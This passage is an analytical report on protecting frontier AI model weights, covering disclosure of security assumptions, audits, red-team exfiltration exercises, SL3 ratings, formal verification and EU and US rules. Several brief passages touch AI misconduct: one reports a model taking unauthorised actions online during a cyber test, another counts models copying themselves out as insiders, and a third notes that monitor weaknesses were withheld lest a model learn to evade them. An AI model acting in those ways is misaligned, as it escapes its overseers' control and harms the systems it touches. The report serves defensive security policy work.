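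Google DeepMind adopts the goals behind RAND's levels but not the benchmark measures that RAND attached to them. This is defensible, since RAND offered those measures as guidance, but it means that "SL3" in the framework identifies which attackers to expect without specifying bandwidth limits or key servers. The levels are also recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind argues that one company's security does much less good if others with similar models don't match it, and allows for its own measures to depend on what they do.

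Google's framework does not list trusted components. Google designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centres, so it has fewer outside companies to trust than a developer that rents both. It still has to trust its administrators, its chip suppliers and the links between its sites, and the framework does not describe how much the protection depends on each.

### The other four

Microsoft aims to secure high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. It does not mention nation-states in this goal, so the reader has to infer that they are out of scope. It lists encrypting weights, restricting access, layering controls in case some fail, and having security testers try to steal weights. For models at its critical level, Microsoft expects to need physical limits on bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world, and says that current practice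 needs further work before it can secure these models.

Amazon gives more technical detail but names no attackers. It builds its protection on the Nitro System, with isolated virtual networks, boundaries around its cloud accounts and encrypted storage. This counts as a stated dependency on a cloud provider, but Amazon is that provider. It writes the security claim, designs the platform and employs the people the platform is supposed to keep out.

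Meta says that it will limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, and protect them against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could use the commercial condition to excuse almost any weakness. xAI says even less, but it does specify the attacker its security should stop, a "motivated non-state actor" trying to steal critical information about its models. This implies that xAI makes no such claim about states.

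### The case for keeping assumptions secret

Developers reasonably worry that publishing more could help attackers. Suppose one of the invented company's eight assumptions is false and an attacker can test one each month. Testing them in random order, the attacker would take four and a half months on average to find the false one, but only one month if a published document pointed to it. The longer search also gives the company more chances to notice the attacker.

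According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on a description of those weaknesses could learn how to avoid the monitor.

Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated a rule of cryptography in 1883 that counts against this secrecy: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The strongest attackers will probably learn a good deal about a developer's defences from former employees, suppliers or earlier break-ins. Customers, regulators and independent researchers have no such sources. Secrecy is therefore more likely to hide a false assumption from people who might get it corrected than from the states most likely to exploit it.

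Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, where changing the key restores security. A company can't replace a badly wired data centre that quickly, so it makes sense to keep a flaw secret until it is repaired. But an assumption is usually much less specific than a flaw. A competent attacker learns nothing new from "We rely on our cloud provider's hypervisor", but does learn something from the name of a server that still lacks a security update. Cohere and NVIDIA already publish what their protections exclude, and AI developers could do the same without revealing settings, system names or unrepaired flaws.

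Some redactions also have a commercial motive. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) said it removed some text because it could help people misuse models, and some because it was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing it. Redactions of the second kind protect the company's business and may have little to do with the safety of the weights. Anthropic labelled its February 2026 redactions as public safety measures, so readers can at least see which reason it is claiming.

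### Showing the full text to selected reviewers

A developer can let a few outsiders read what it withholds from the public. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave the complete text to METR and to an internal team of critics, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages the public could not see, and on a separate document of unpublished evidence. That review was about AI systems automating research, though. METR's access shows that the arrangement is practical, but not that anyone independent has approved the redacted caveats on weight security.

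In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation that would build on this with risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-level access. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), his plan would have companies share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it, and would include simulated attacks on the safeguards that protect model weights.

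Hot Air opposes the plan, arguing that the likely evaluators belong to a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and would end up regulating its competitors. The article gives no example of such ties distorting a review, but it is fair to require independent reviewers when nobody else can read the evidence. A regulator could choose the reviewers, or a company could use several with different funders.

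Access is another weak point. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but says companies have not given them everything an employee would see, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Access is harder to grant for weight security, because a reviewer who can examine every key store and administrator account becomes another sophisticated insider, and an attacker could steal the reviewer's copy of the unredacted report. Reading the report on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft.

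The public also needs to know whether a published claim is still true once the redacted text is restored. This is a separate question from whether the redactions are appropriate, and a reviewer could answer it without revealing any secrets. For the August report, it would be enough to know that someone qualified had read all six caveats and still believed that Anthropic could keep organised criminals away from its weights.

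## How are the assumptions checked in practice?

Even a complete security report describes only what the developer believes about its systems. Checking those beliefs requires examining the systems themselves. The methods range from sampling records to proving theorems, and those that give stronger evidence tend to cover less. An auditor can review a whole company in a few weeks, while specialists might need longer than that to prove a property of one small program.

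### Compliance audits

Companies that sell software to other businesses usually undergo two kinds of audit, and Anthropic and OpenAI advertise both. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls to meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether those controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over several months.

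ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. A certification body checks that the company has identified its risks, chosen controls to deal with them and kept both under review. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Both kinds of auditor mostly see policies, staff interviews and samples of records. Sampling can reveal sloppy habits, but it's a poor way to find an attack. Suppose the invented company makes 5,000 changes to its cloud account in a year, and an auditor picks 25 at random to check that two administrators approved each one. If 1 percent of changes lacked a second approval, the sample would have about a 22 percent chance of including at least one. If an intruder had made a single unapproved change, the chance of picking it would be 0.5 percent.

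A clean audit gives some reason to believe that former employees lose their accounts, new ones go through background checks, and the company keeps an inventory of its equipment. This supports the assumptions about the control plane and insiders. But the company sets the audit's scope, so an audit of a chatbot service could leave out a research cluster that holds another copy of the same weights. Outsiders also have trouble checking the scope of a SOC 2 report, because companies normally show the full text only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

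### Standards written for other buildings

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the way AI data centres actually work. Its main finding is that the standards were not designed for AI training. The comparison covers sites that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models, and the foundation warns that adding inference would complicate the problem. Most of the gaps it found also matter for serving.

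The biggest assumption in ordinary security standards is that the important traffic crosses the boundary of the data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most of the data moves between accelerators, over connections with no point where anyone could inspect or block it. An auditor can therefore confirm that the company uses a firewall to inspect traffic at the boundary without learning anything about the connections that carry the weights. The boundary matters more for a public service, since every request crosses it, but a model spread over several racks still depends on the internal connections.

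The standards also give too little weight to the management systems. In an AI cluster, the same tools manage firmware, scheduling and the network for thousands of machines, so a break-in can spread to all of them, whereas an intruder in one server's management chip at an ordinary company controls only that server. The foundation recommends putting these systems in "Tier 0", the class security engineers reserve for systems that control everything else.

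During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights, but a conventional audit might class it as a backup. The foundation found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints. A serving company has the same problem with the stored files its servers load the model from.

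Buyers also have little power to demand better security from makers of AI accelerators, because there are so few of them. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the volume of data in a cluster, and isolating suspicious machines wastes expensive computing time. Few standards outside classified work cover electromagnetic emissions.

Any data centre still needs many of the standards' controls. But developers currently have to treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, and outsiders have no agreed basis for judging the improvised ones. The foundation suggests that, until an AI-specific standard exists, developers start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs something different.

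### Testing the configuration against a catalogue

Six months later, on 25 August 2026, RAND published a catalogue of this kind, the SL3 framework. Its 262 controls adapt NIST's general catalogue to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer that started on the day of publication and took the planned six to twelve months would finish between late February and late August 2027.

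NIST's companion guide for assessors describes three ways to check a control, which can give very different results: examining documents, interviewing people and testing the mechanism. For the two-administrator rule, an assessor could read the policy or ask the administrators whether they follow it, but only having one of them try to change a setting alone would show whether the system enforces the rule.

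The developer's engineers usually run the configuration tests, sometimes with outside assessors, and they can see live settings that an auditor might see only as screenshots. They can also automate many of the tests and repeat them every hour. This partly solves the problem that a serving cluster keeps changing, because a test that passed in the morning will fail in the afternoon if someone has since opened a new route. The tests work best on the assumptions about the control plane, the cap on outbound data, and the encryption of known links.

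A pass leaves two large uncertainties. A correctly configured program may still contain a flaw, and the catalogue may omit the condition that turns out to be false. Partial scores are also hard to interpret. A developer that had implemented 254 of the 262 controls would score 97 percent, but the eight missing ones might all protect the key server. A list of which of the 31 attack vectors remain open would be more useful.

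### Hired attackers

A red team is a group of specialists a company pays to attack it. Since 2024, RAND has advised AI companies to hire outside red teams that imitate the attackers the companies worry about. A red team can discover that several small weaknesses combine into a serious one, which someone working through a list of controls would probably miss.

The team's findings depend on where it starts. If it starts with only the company's public website, it might spend most of its time trying to get in. Alternatively, the company can give the team control of one inference server and ask how much data it can get out. Engineers call this an assumed-breach exercise. It tests isolation better because it examines the protection that remains after a break-in. The team doesn't need real weights for this. It can use a file of random numbers the same size to check whether the cap works and whether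 anyone notices, and the test is just as good.

If testers get the model weights out, at least one security assumption is false. If they fail, how much that supports the assumptions depends on how much effort they made. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. RAND's definition of a standard operation by a leading state allows for 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is 260 times as much.

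The law and the contract also bar testers from blackmailing an employee, tampering with a shipment of accelerators, or breaking into the cloud provider without its permission. A typical exercise therefore gives strong evidence about the control plane and the known routes out, but almost none about collusion, suppliers or counterfeit hardware.

Public accounts of physical reviews are rare. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes how Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose allegations of theft were discussed earlier, visited a top US technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. TIME does not report that the team tried to break in. The Harrises' report claims that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. This would be sabotage and wouldn't give anyone the weights, but an audit of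 policies and records would be unlikely to find a single component that could be attacked so cheaply.

### Automated search for flaws

AI models can now look for software flaws far faster than people can. In the first month of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The network company Cloudflare alone flagged 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

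Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and got 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. The model was therefore more reliable at finding flaws than at rating their severity.

Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different* points out that many of the partner companies using Mythos had already passed industry audits, paid outsiders to report bugs and run their own red teams, yet the model still found thousands more bugs. The post doesn't break the numbers down by company, so they are only a rough guide. Still, this is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a clean audit or an unsuccessful red-team attack from before such models existed.

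Anthropic has also used the same methods on its own systems. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage that Birchtree quotes, he added that the number did not mean Anthropic had been unusually insecure, because AI-driven searches were finding similar numbers across the industry.

The count is good evidence that Anthropic searched seriously and had the staff to act on the results, but it's much weaker evidence about the safety of the weights. An "issue" could be an outdated library on a test machine or a bug that gives an outsider control of the key server. The count isn't broken down by severity or system, and readers can't tell from it how many issues are still open, how long the flaws had been there, or whether anyone had used one.

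A large number of fixes could mean that few flaws remain, or that the code contains so many that any search will find thousands. Engineers estimate how many remain with a method borrowed from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Two teams search the same code independently. Suppose one finds 600 flaws, the other finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 500 ÷ 0.5, or 1,000. The two teams have found 800 different flaws between them, so about 200 remain.

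The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if they use the same model. Even so, an outsider would learn more from how much the teams' findings overlap than from the total number of flaws found. The number of new flaws found per week of equally thorough searching would also be more informative than the total, since the weekly number should fall as the code improves.

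Flaws must also be fixed once they are found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects, but only 629 (about 12 percent) had a confirmed fix. Serving systems run a lot of open-source software. A developer can fix its own code quickly, but for open-source code it may have to wait for volunteers or write its own patch. Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, compared with an industry norm of 90 days. The shorter period puts more pressure on maintainers to fix flaws quickly, but it also gives attackers earlier access to the details of any that remain unfixed.

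Automated search mainly tests whether the server software has vulnerabilities that would let an attacker in. It can also find a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier if the developer has the source code. It can't find an unrecorded cable or an administrator who takes bribes.

### Rated at or just below SL3

The methods described so far produce long lists of results. A security level summarizes them in one number. In December 2026, the press reported such numbers for two frontier developers, making them public for the first time.

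On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not independently verify the report. The accounts do not identify who carried out the assessments, when, or which systems they examined.

One named source, Brianna Rosen, supported the ratings. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN reports in *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* that Rosen is now research director at IAPS, the think tank whose work on data centres appears earlier. Rosen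 said that a higher level would require air-gapped systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for staff, all of which would slow development.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters, but both later gave statements, which Protothema reports. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment and more co-operation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security a main priority and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet, Anthropic also pointed to its delayed training run, the employees it had moved to security and its new restrictions on development computers. ynet also reports that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

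As reported, neither reply disputes the rating. The rating also fits Thiergart's informal 2025 estimate that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, and Anthropic's admission that it cannot promise to stop the strongest states. The ratings are therefore plausible, but outsiders cannot check them.

A system at SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates, so a company just below that level may not reliably stop them. Some coverage made "at or just below SL3" sound more reassuring than this. Free Press Journal, for example, writes that the companies' safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals.

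This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that it is highly protected against organised criminals, but both could be true because SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its claim. A company could be well defended against criminal gangs and still miss SL3 because too many employees can access the weights. A single number doesn't show whether the weakness is in the defences against outsiders or insiders.

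Assessors can also mean different things by a security level, since RAND defines each one by both a class of attacker and a list of benchmark measures. One assessor might count the measures a company has adopted, while another judges whether a crime syndicate's attack would succeed. A company that had adopted every measure but misconfigured its key server would do well on the first assessment and poorly on the second.

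A rating is probably most useful for comparing a developer's security with the attackers it faces. SL3 falls well short of what is needed to stop a determined state, by more than any plausible error in the assessments. A rating is much less useful for finding the weakest assumption. It may also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic set up its restricted clusters only recently and may have left other copies of its weights elsewhere.

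### What a proof covers

RAND's secure inference data centres use formal verification for their protocols. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and then construct a proof that the program always does it. Another program, the proof checker, verifies every step of the proof.

The invented company's gateway would be a good candidate. If *B*(*t*) is the number of bytes it sends during the second that begins at time *t*, the specification could be:

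*B*(*t*) ≤ 100,000 for every time *t* and every possible sequence of messages

A proof would rule out any bug in the gateway's program that lets an intruder exceed the cap. Engineers could also prove that the key server releases a key only if the attestation report has a valid signature and lists an approved program. They could prove that the loader is memory-safe, meaning that no prompt can make it read or write outside its assigned memory. Many of the most serious software attacks depend on such reads or writes.

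On 4 June 2026, RAND published a report on whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" on which AI runs, in the words of Society Speaks' discussion page about the report, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The answer depends heavily on how much of that infrastructure it is practical to verify.

Verification has traditionally been slow. By 2009, Australian researchers had spent roughly 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, the best-known verified operating system core, which has under 10,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel, which runs most servers, has tens of millions. AI may speed up verification by writing much of the proof. *High Voltage* describes an attempt to test this by the verification company Galois and the AI firm Math, Inc., with funding from RAND. They aim to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the software in Linux that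 creates encrypted connections between machines.

Those lines handle the handshake, in which two machines identify each other and agree on keys. A successful proof would show that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and is memory safe. This would considerably strengthen the assumption that an encrypted link is trustworthy, but it would not stop someone who had stolen one machine's key.

Every proof rests on conditions of this kind. For the gateway, they include the following:

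- The specification covers everything that matters. If it limits replies but forgets error messages, an intruder can send the weights out as error messages.
- The gateway's clock is right. If an intruder makes it run ten times too fast, the program will allow ten times as much data per real second, and a terabyte will leave in under 12 days instead of 116.
- The machine runs the verified program, and its processor behaves as the proof assumes.
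- There is no other way out.

A proof about the key server has an equally serious gap. An attacker who has extracted a processor's signing key, as researchers did with TEE.fail, can forge an attestation report with a valid signature. The key server would then release the key it holds to the attacker while still behaving as the proof says it should.

Verification therefore suits small components with a fixed job, such as the gateway and the key server, much better than the large, constantly changing software that runs the model. RAND's design for secure inference data centres accepts fixed software partly for this reason. A developer of a public chatbot could still verify the few programs that everything else depends on, and update them rarely.

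### Reviewers are also a way in

These checks all work better with more access, but everyone with access is another person an attacker can target. The closest study of this problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It had funding from Google and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The report focuses on outsiders who evaluate models, such as METR, but also covers access to the machines that serve the models.

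The report distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can also see some internal information or fine-tune the model. The highest level includes the weights, the architecture and detailed documentation. The report then rates how much each kind of access contributes to several risks. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route.

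Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through access to inference infrastructure as medium. For this kind of access, they rate only two risks as high, stolen credentials and access that continues after the review ends, because infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They rate the risk of theft as high for permission to read the weights themselves. They call the ratings indicative, and many rest on expert judgement because companies disclose few incidents.

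In February 2023 Meta gave approved external researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure. Meta had vetted the researchers but had no technical means of controlling the files after download.

Testing can also put other people's systems at risk. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards. They needed this setup to measure what the model could do, but it also made the model more dangerous if something went wrong.

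To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators work with the weights inside protected hardware that prevents them from exporting anything, while the developer logs their sessions. Evaluators' credentials should expire automatically, and the developer should look for dormant accounts after each review. Hurel and colleagues also recommend assessing the evaluator's own security before granting access.

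Unlike a model evaluation, a security review can often be done without the weights. A red team can try to steal random numbers stored in their place, and an assessor without an administrator account can watch an administrator attempt a forbidden change. Verifying the gateway requires only its source code. Reviewers may need deeper access to look for unrecorded paths, but the developer can limit that access to a few people for a few days.

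The findings also need protection. Until the company fixes the flaws a red team used, an attacker could use a list of them to break in. A reviewer who stores the report on an ordinary laptop could undo much of the review's benefit. Hurel and colleagues give a high rating to accidental exposure of evaluation results, even though they rank that kind of access among the least risky overall.

A developer can make a review less risky by restricting access, but too much restriction makes the review uninformative. An assessor who sees only documents the developer selected can't discover an open port, and a red team with a week and no starting access will probably report that it found nothing serious. Readers can't judge a favourable result without knowing what the reviewers could see.

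### Which method tests which assumption

In the table, "directly" means that the check would have a good chance of failing if the assumption were false. "Indirectly" means that the check covers something that affects how likely the assumption is to be true. A dagger (†) marks a pairing of check and assumption for which there is no public evidence about a system that serves a frontier model. Reports from audits, configuration tests and attack exercises usually stay private, so outsiders may be unable to read the results even where those columns have no dagger.

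The methods find ways an intruder could get in, but none directly tests whether an intruder is already inside. A developer has to check for that separately.

| Assumption | Audit | Configuration test | Attack exercise | Flaw search | Rating | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every path out is known | Indirectly | Directly | Directly | No | Indirectly † | No |
| Links are trusted | Indirectly | Directly | Indirectly | Indirectly † | Indirectly † | Indirectly † |
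| The control plane is protected | Indirectly | Directly | Directly | Indirectly † | Indirectly † | Indirectly † |
| No machine inside is compromised | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly † | Indirectly † | Indirectly † |
| Hardware and firmware are genuine | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No | Indirectly † | No |
| Insiders do not collude | Indirectly | No | No | No | Indirectly † | No |
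| Suppliers are honest | Indirectly | No | No | Indirectly † | Indirectly † | Indirectly † |
| Permitted outputs are small compared with the weights | No | Directly † | Directly | No | Indirectly † | Indirectly † |

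## What must developers disclose or have audited?

Developers mostly decide which of these checks to pay for and what to publish about the results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and state laws in California, New York and Illinois now limit that freedom. In an accord with the White House, six companies have also voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors. None of these measures explicitly requires a developer to state its security assumptions, though the EU code comes close.

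In the table, a "large developer" is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| Rules | Dates | Who is covered | What they require on weights | Independent check of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | Named attackers, listed controls, and an explanation of how the controls stop the attackers | Only if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
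| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers | A general description | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers | A description "in detail" | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Large developers | A general description | Annual audit of compliance |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Six companies | Nothing explicit | An audit of unclear scope |

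### The attackers a developer must name

The EU code gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies may instead show that they comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the law by demanding information, requesting access to a model or ordering its recall.

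Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must protect a model and its physical infrastructure until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

The company must define a security goal, which specifies the attackers its protection should stop. The goal has to include any attackers the company expects, and at least these:

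- **Outsiders who do not work for a state.** The code describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These are people with access to sensitive resources, such as senior managers, disgruntled employees and planted spies. AI models that try to copy themselves out also count, as do accidental leaks.

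This minimum is very close to RAND's SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses SL3 as a sample goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the press has reported, even leading developers may have trouble meeting the minimum.

A signatory that excluded sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, would have to explain how its security goal still covers insiders. The code is less clear about states. It does not name them, so a company must include them only if it expects them to attack. A frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect this, but the company makes the initial judgement.

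### The listed measures

The code sets 25 security objectives and lists measures for achieving each one. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The measures support some of the eight assumptions much better than others.

| Assumption | Related measures in the EU code |
|---|---|
| Every path out is known | A register of every device and location that stores weights; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
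| Links are trusted | Encryption of weights in transit |
| The control plane is protected | Zero trust; multi-factor login; a check of who and what may access the weights at least every six months |
| No machine inside is compromised | Software updates; security reviews of interfaces to the weights; confidential computing "as appropriate"; intrusion detection |
| Hardware and firmware are genuine | Inspections for unauthorised devices, but nothing on where the hardware came from |
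| Insiders do not collude | Background checks; integrity tests; fewer people with access |
| Suppliers are honest | None |
| Permitted outputs are small compared with the weights | Limits on output rates, with no figure |

The list does not include a two-person rule, a control Anthropic already reports using. It requires a register of stored copies but no inventory of network connections, so a company could account for every copy of its weights and still overlook an open management port.

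### What the EU's regulator gets to read

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report containing its security goal, all its security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal. The signatory must justify any departure from the listed measures and can redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary, and the signatory may remove sensitive security and commercial details from it.

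The company must also explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would fail. If the explanation depends on the weights staying secret, the list should include events such as an attacker taking over the cloud provider's hypervisor. This is the closest any of the rules comes to requiring a company to list its security assumptions. But the clause covers risk in general, and the code mentions "assumptions" only in connection with forecasts of future capabilities and the ways people will use a model, so a company could reasonably dispute that the requirement applies to its security assumptions.

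The code requires regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge whether it is. The code also calls for frequent red-teaming of the company's security, but employees can do it. A developer with a strong security team could therefore follow the code without any outsider testing whether its weights are secure. The rule for testing a model's dangerous capabilities is much stricter. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

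The AI Office can ask for more information, but it needs specialists to judge the answers. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting urged it to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Nearly the same clause in three states

The three state laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must cover the security practices that stop anyone, inside or outside the company, from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and Illinois's law require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these practices. New York's law, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026), requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of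 the laws specifies which attackers to defend against, which controls to use or what security level to meet.

They also leave "unreleased" undefined. It could mean any weights the developer has not published, including those of a chatbot with millions of users, or only the weights of models not yet on sale, which would exclude public serving infrastructure. The broader reading makes more sense because a closed model's weights are still secret after its launch, but the text allows either.

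A developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, which makes any control it publishes an enforceable promise. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, $3 million for later ones. The fines make published controls more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

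The laws do not necessarily require a developer to report a theft either. Stolen weights count as a reportable critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. If a foreign agency stole a model and used it quietly, the developer might have no duty to tell the state. The EU code, by contrast, treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt.

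### Will the auditors look at the weights?

A committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 in 2025 to require annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no such requirement. Illinois became the first state to adopt one when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses compliance with the section that contains the weights clause. The audit therefore covers weight security, but mainly by checking whether the developer does what it promised in its framework. The auditor can test a specific promise, such as two-person approval for access to weights, but can test very little if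 the developer promised only "strong security".

The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, but the Act does not make clear whether these include technical security. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives examples such as a designated safety officer, board oversight and procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor who interpreted the term this way could assess these controls without examining technical systems such as a key server.

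Even so, the audit would let an outsider read the unredacted version of anything the developer publishes under the Act. If that included a document like Anthropic's August Risk Report, the auditor could read its six redacted caveats about the company's security controls. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it too.

The White House accord, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (for xAI) and Nvidia, is vaguer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

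The accord calls for controls that should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas like cybersecurity, and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Here, "cybersecurity" most naturally means what a model can do to other people's computers. The audit would probably cover a model that copied out its own weights, but probably not a human thief who copied them.

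Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. Those standards could bring weight security into the scope of the audits. If they cover only model behaviour, a company could pass its audit with poorly guarded weights.

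### A developer that never mentions its cloud provider

Suppose the invented company is now large enough for all the state laws to apply, and has joined the EU code and the accord. It publishes an accurate list of controls: encrypted weights, a key server that checks attestation, a gateway with a cap, and approval by two administrators. It does not mention that it also trusts its cloud provider, which runs the hypervisor and guards the building.

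The company would probably comply with California law. Its list describes its practices, and the law does not require the company to explain what those practices depend on, so it can leave out the provider. Its legal risk would be greater if it had also claimed that nobody outside the company could read the weights, because the provider's control of the hypervisor might make that claim misleading.

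New York requires detail, which gives the regulator more room to object, but the company would probably pass there too. In Illinois, the auditor would find that all four controls exist and work as described. The auditor might well notice how much depends on the provider, but failing to mention this does not clearly violate the Act, so the company could receive a clean audit report.

The White House accord would not stop the company either, because it does not require a list of security controls. Its audits also might not cover the provider. Microsoft and Amazon both rent machines to AI developers, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

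Under the EU code, the list would probably be enough for the public summary but not for the confidential report. The code's measures include restricting physical access to data centres and inspecting them for unauthorised people and devices. A company that rents its machines must rely on the provider for both or justify an alternative, and either way it would have to discuss the provider. It must also explain how it stops insiders, who plausibly include the provider's technicians because the code defines insiders by their access to sensitive resources rather than by their employer.

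This conclusion is uncertain because the code's security measures never mention cloud providers. The AI Office might accept a report that stated only that access to the building was restricted, and the public would have no way of knowing whether the Office had asked for more.

### How general should the wording be?

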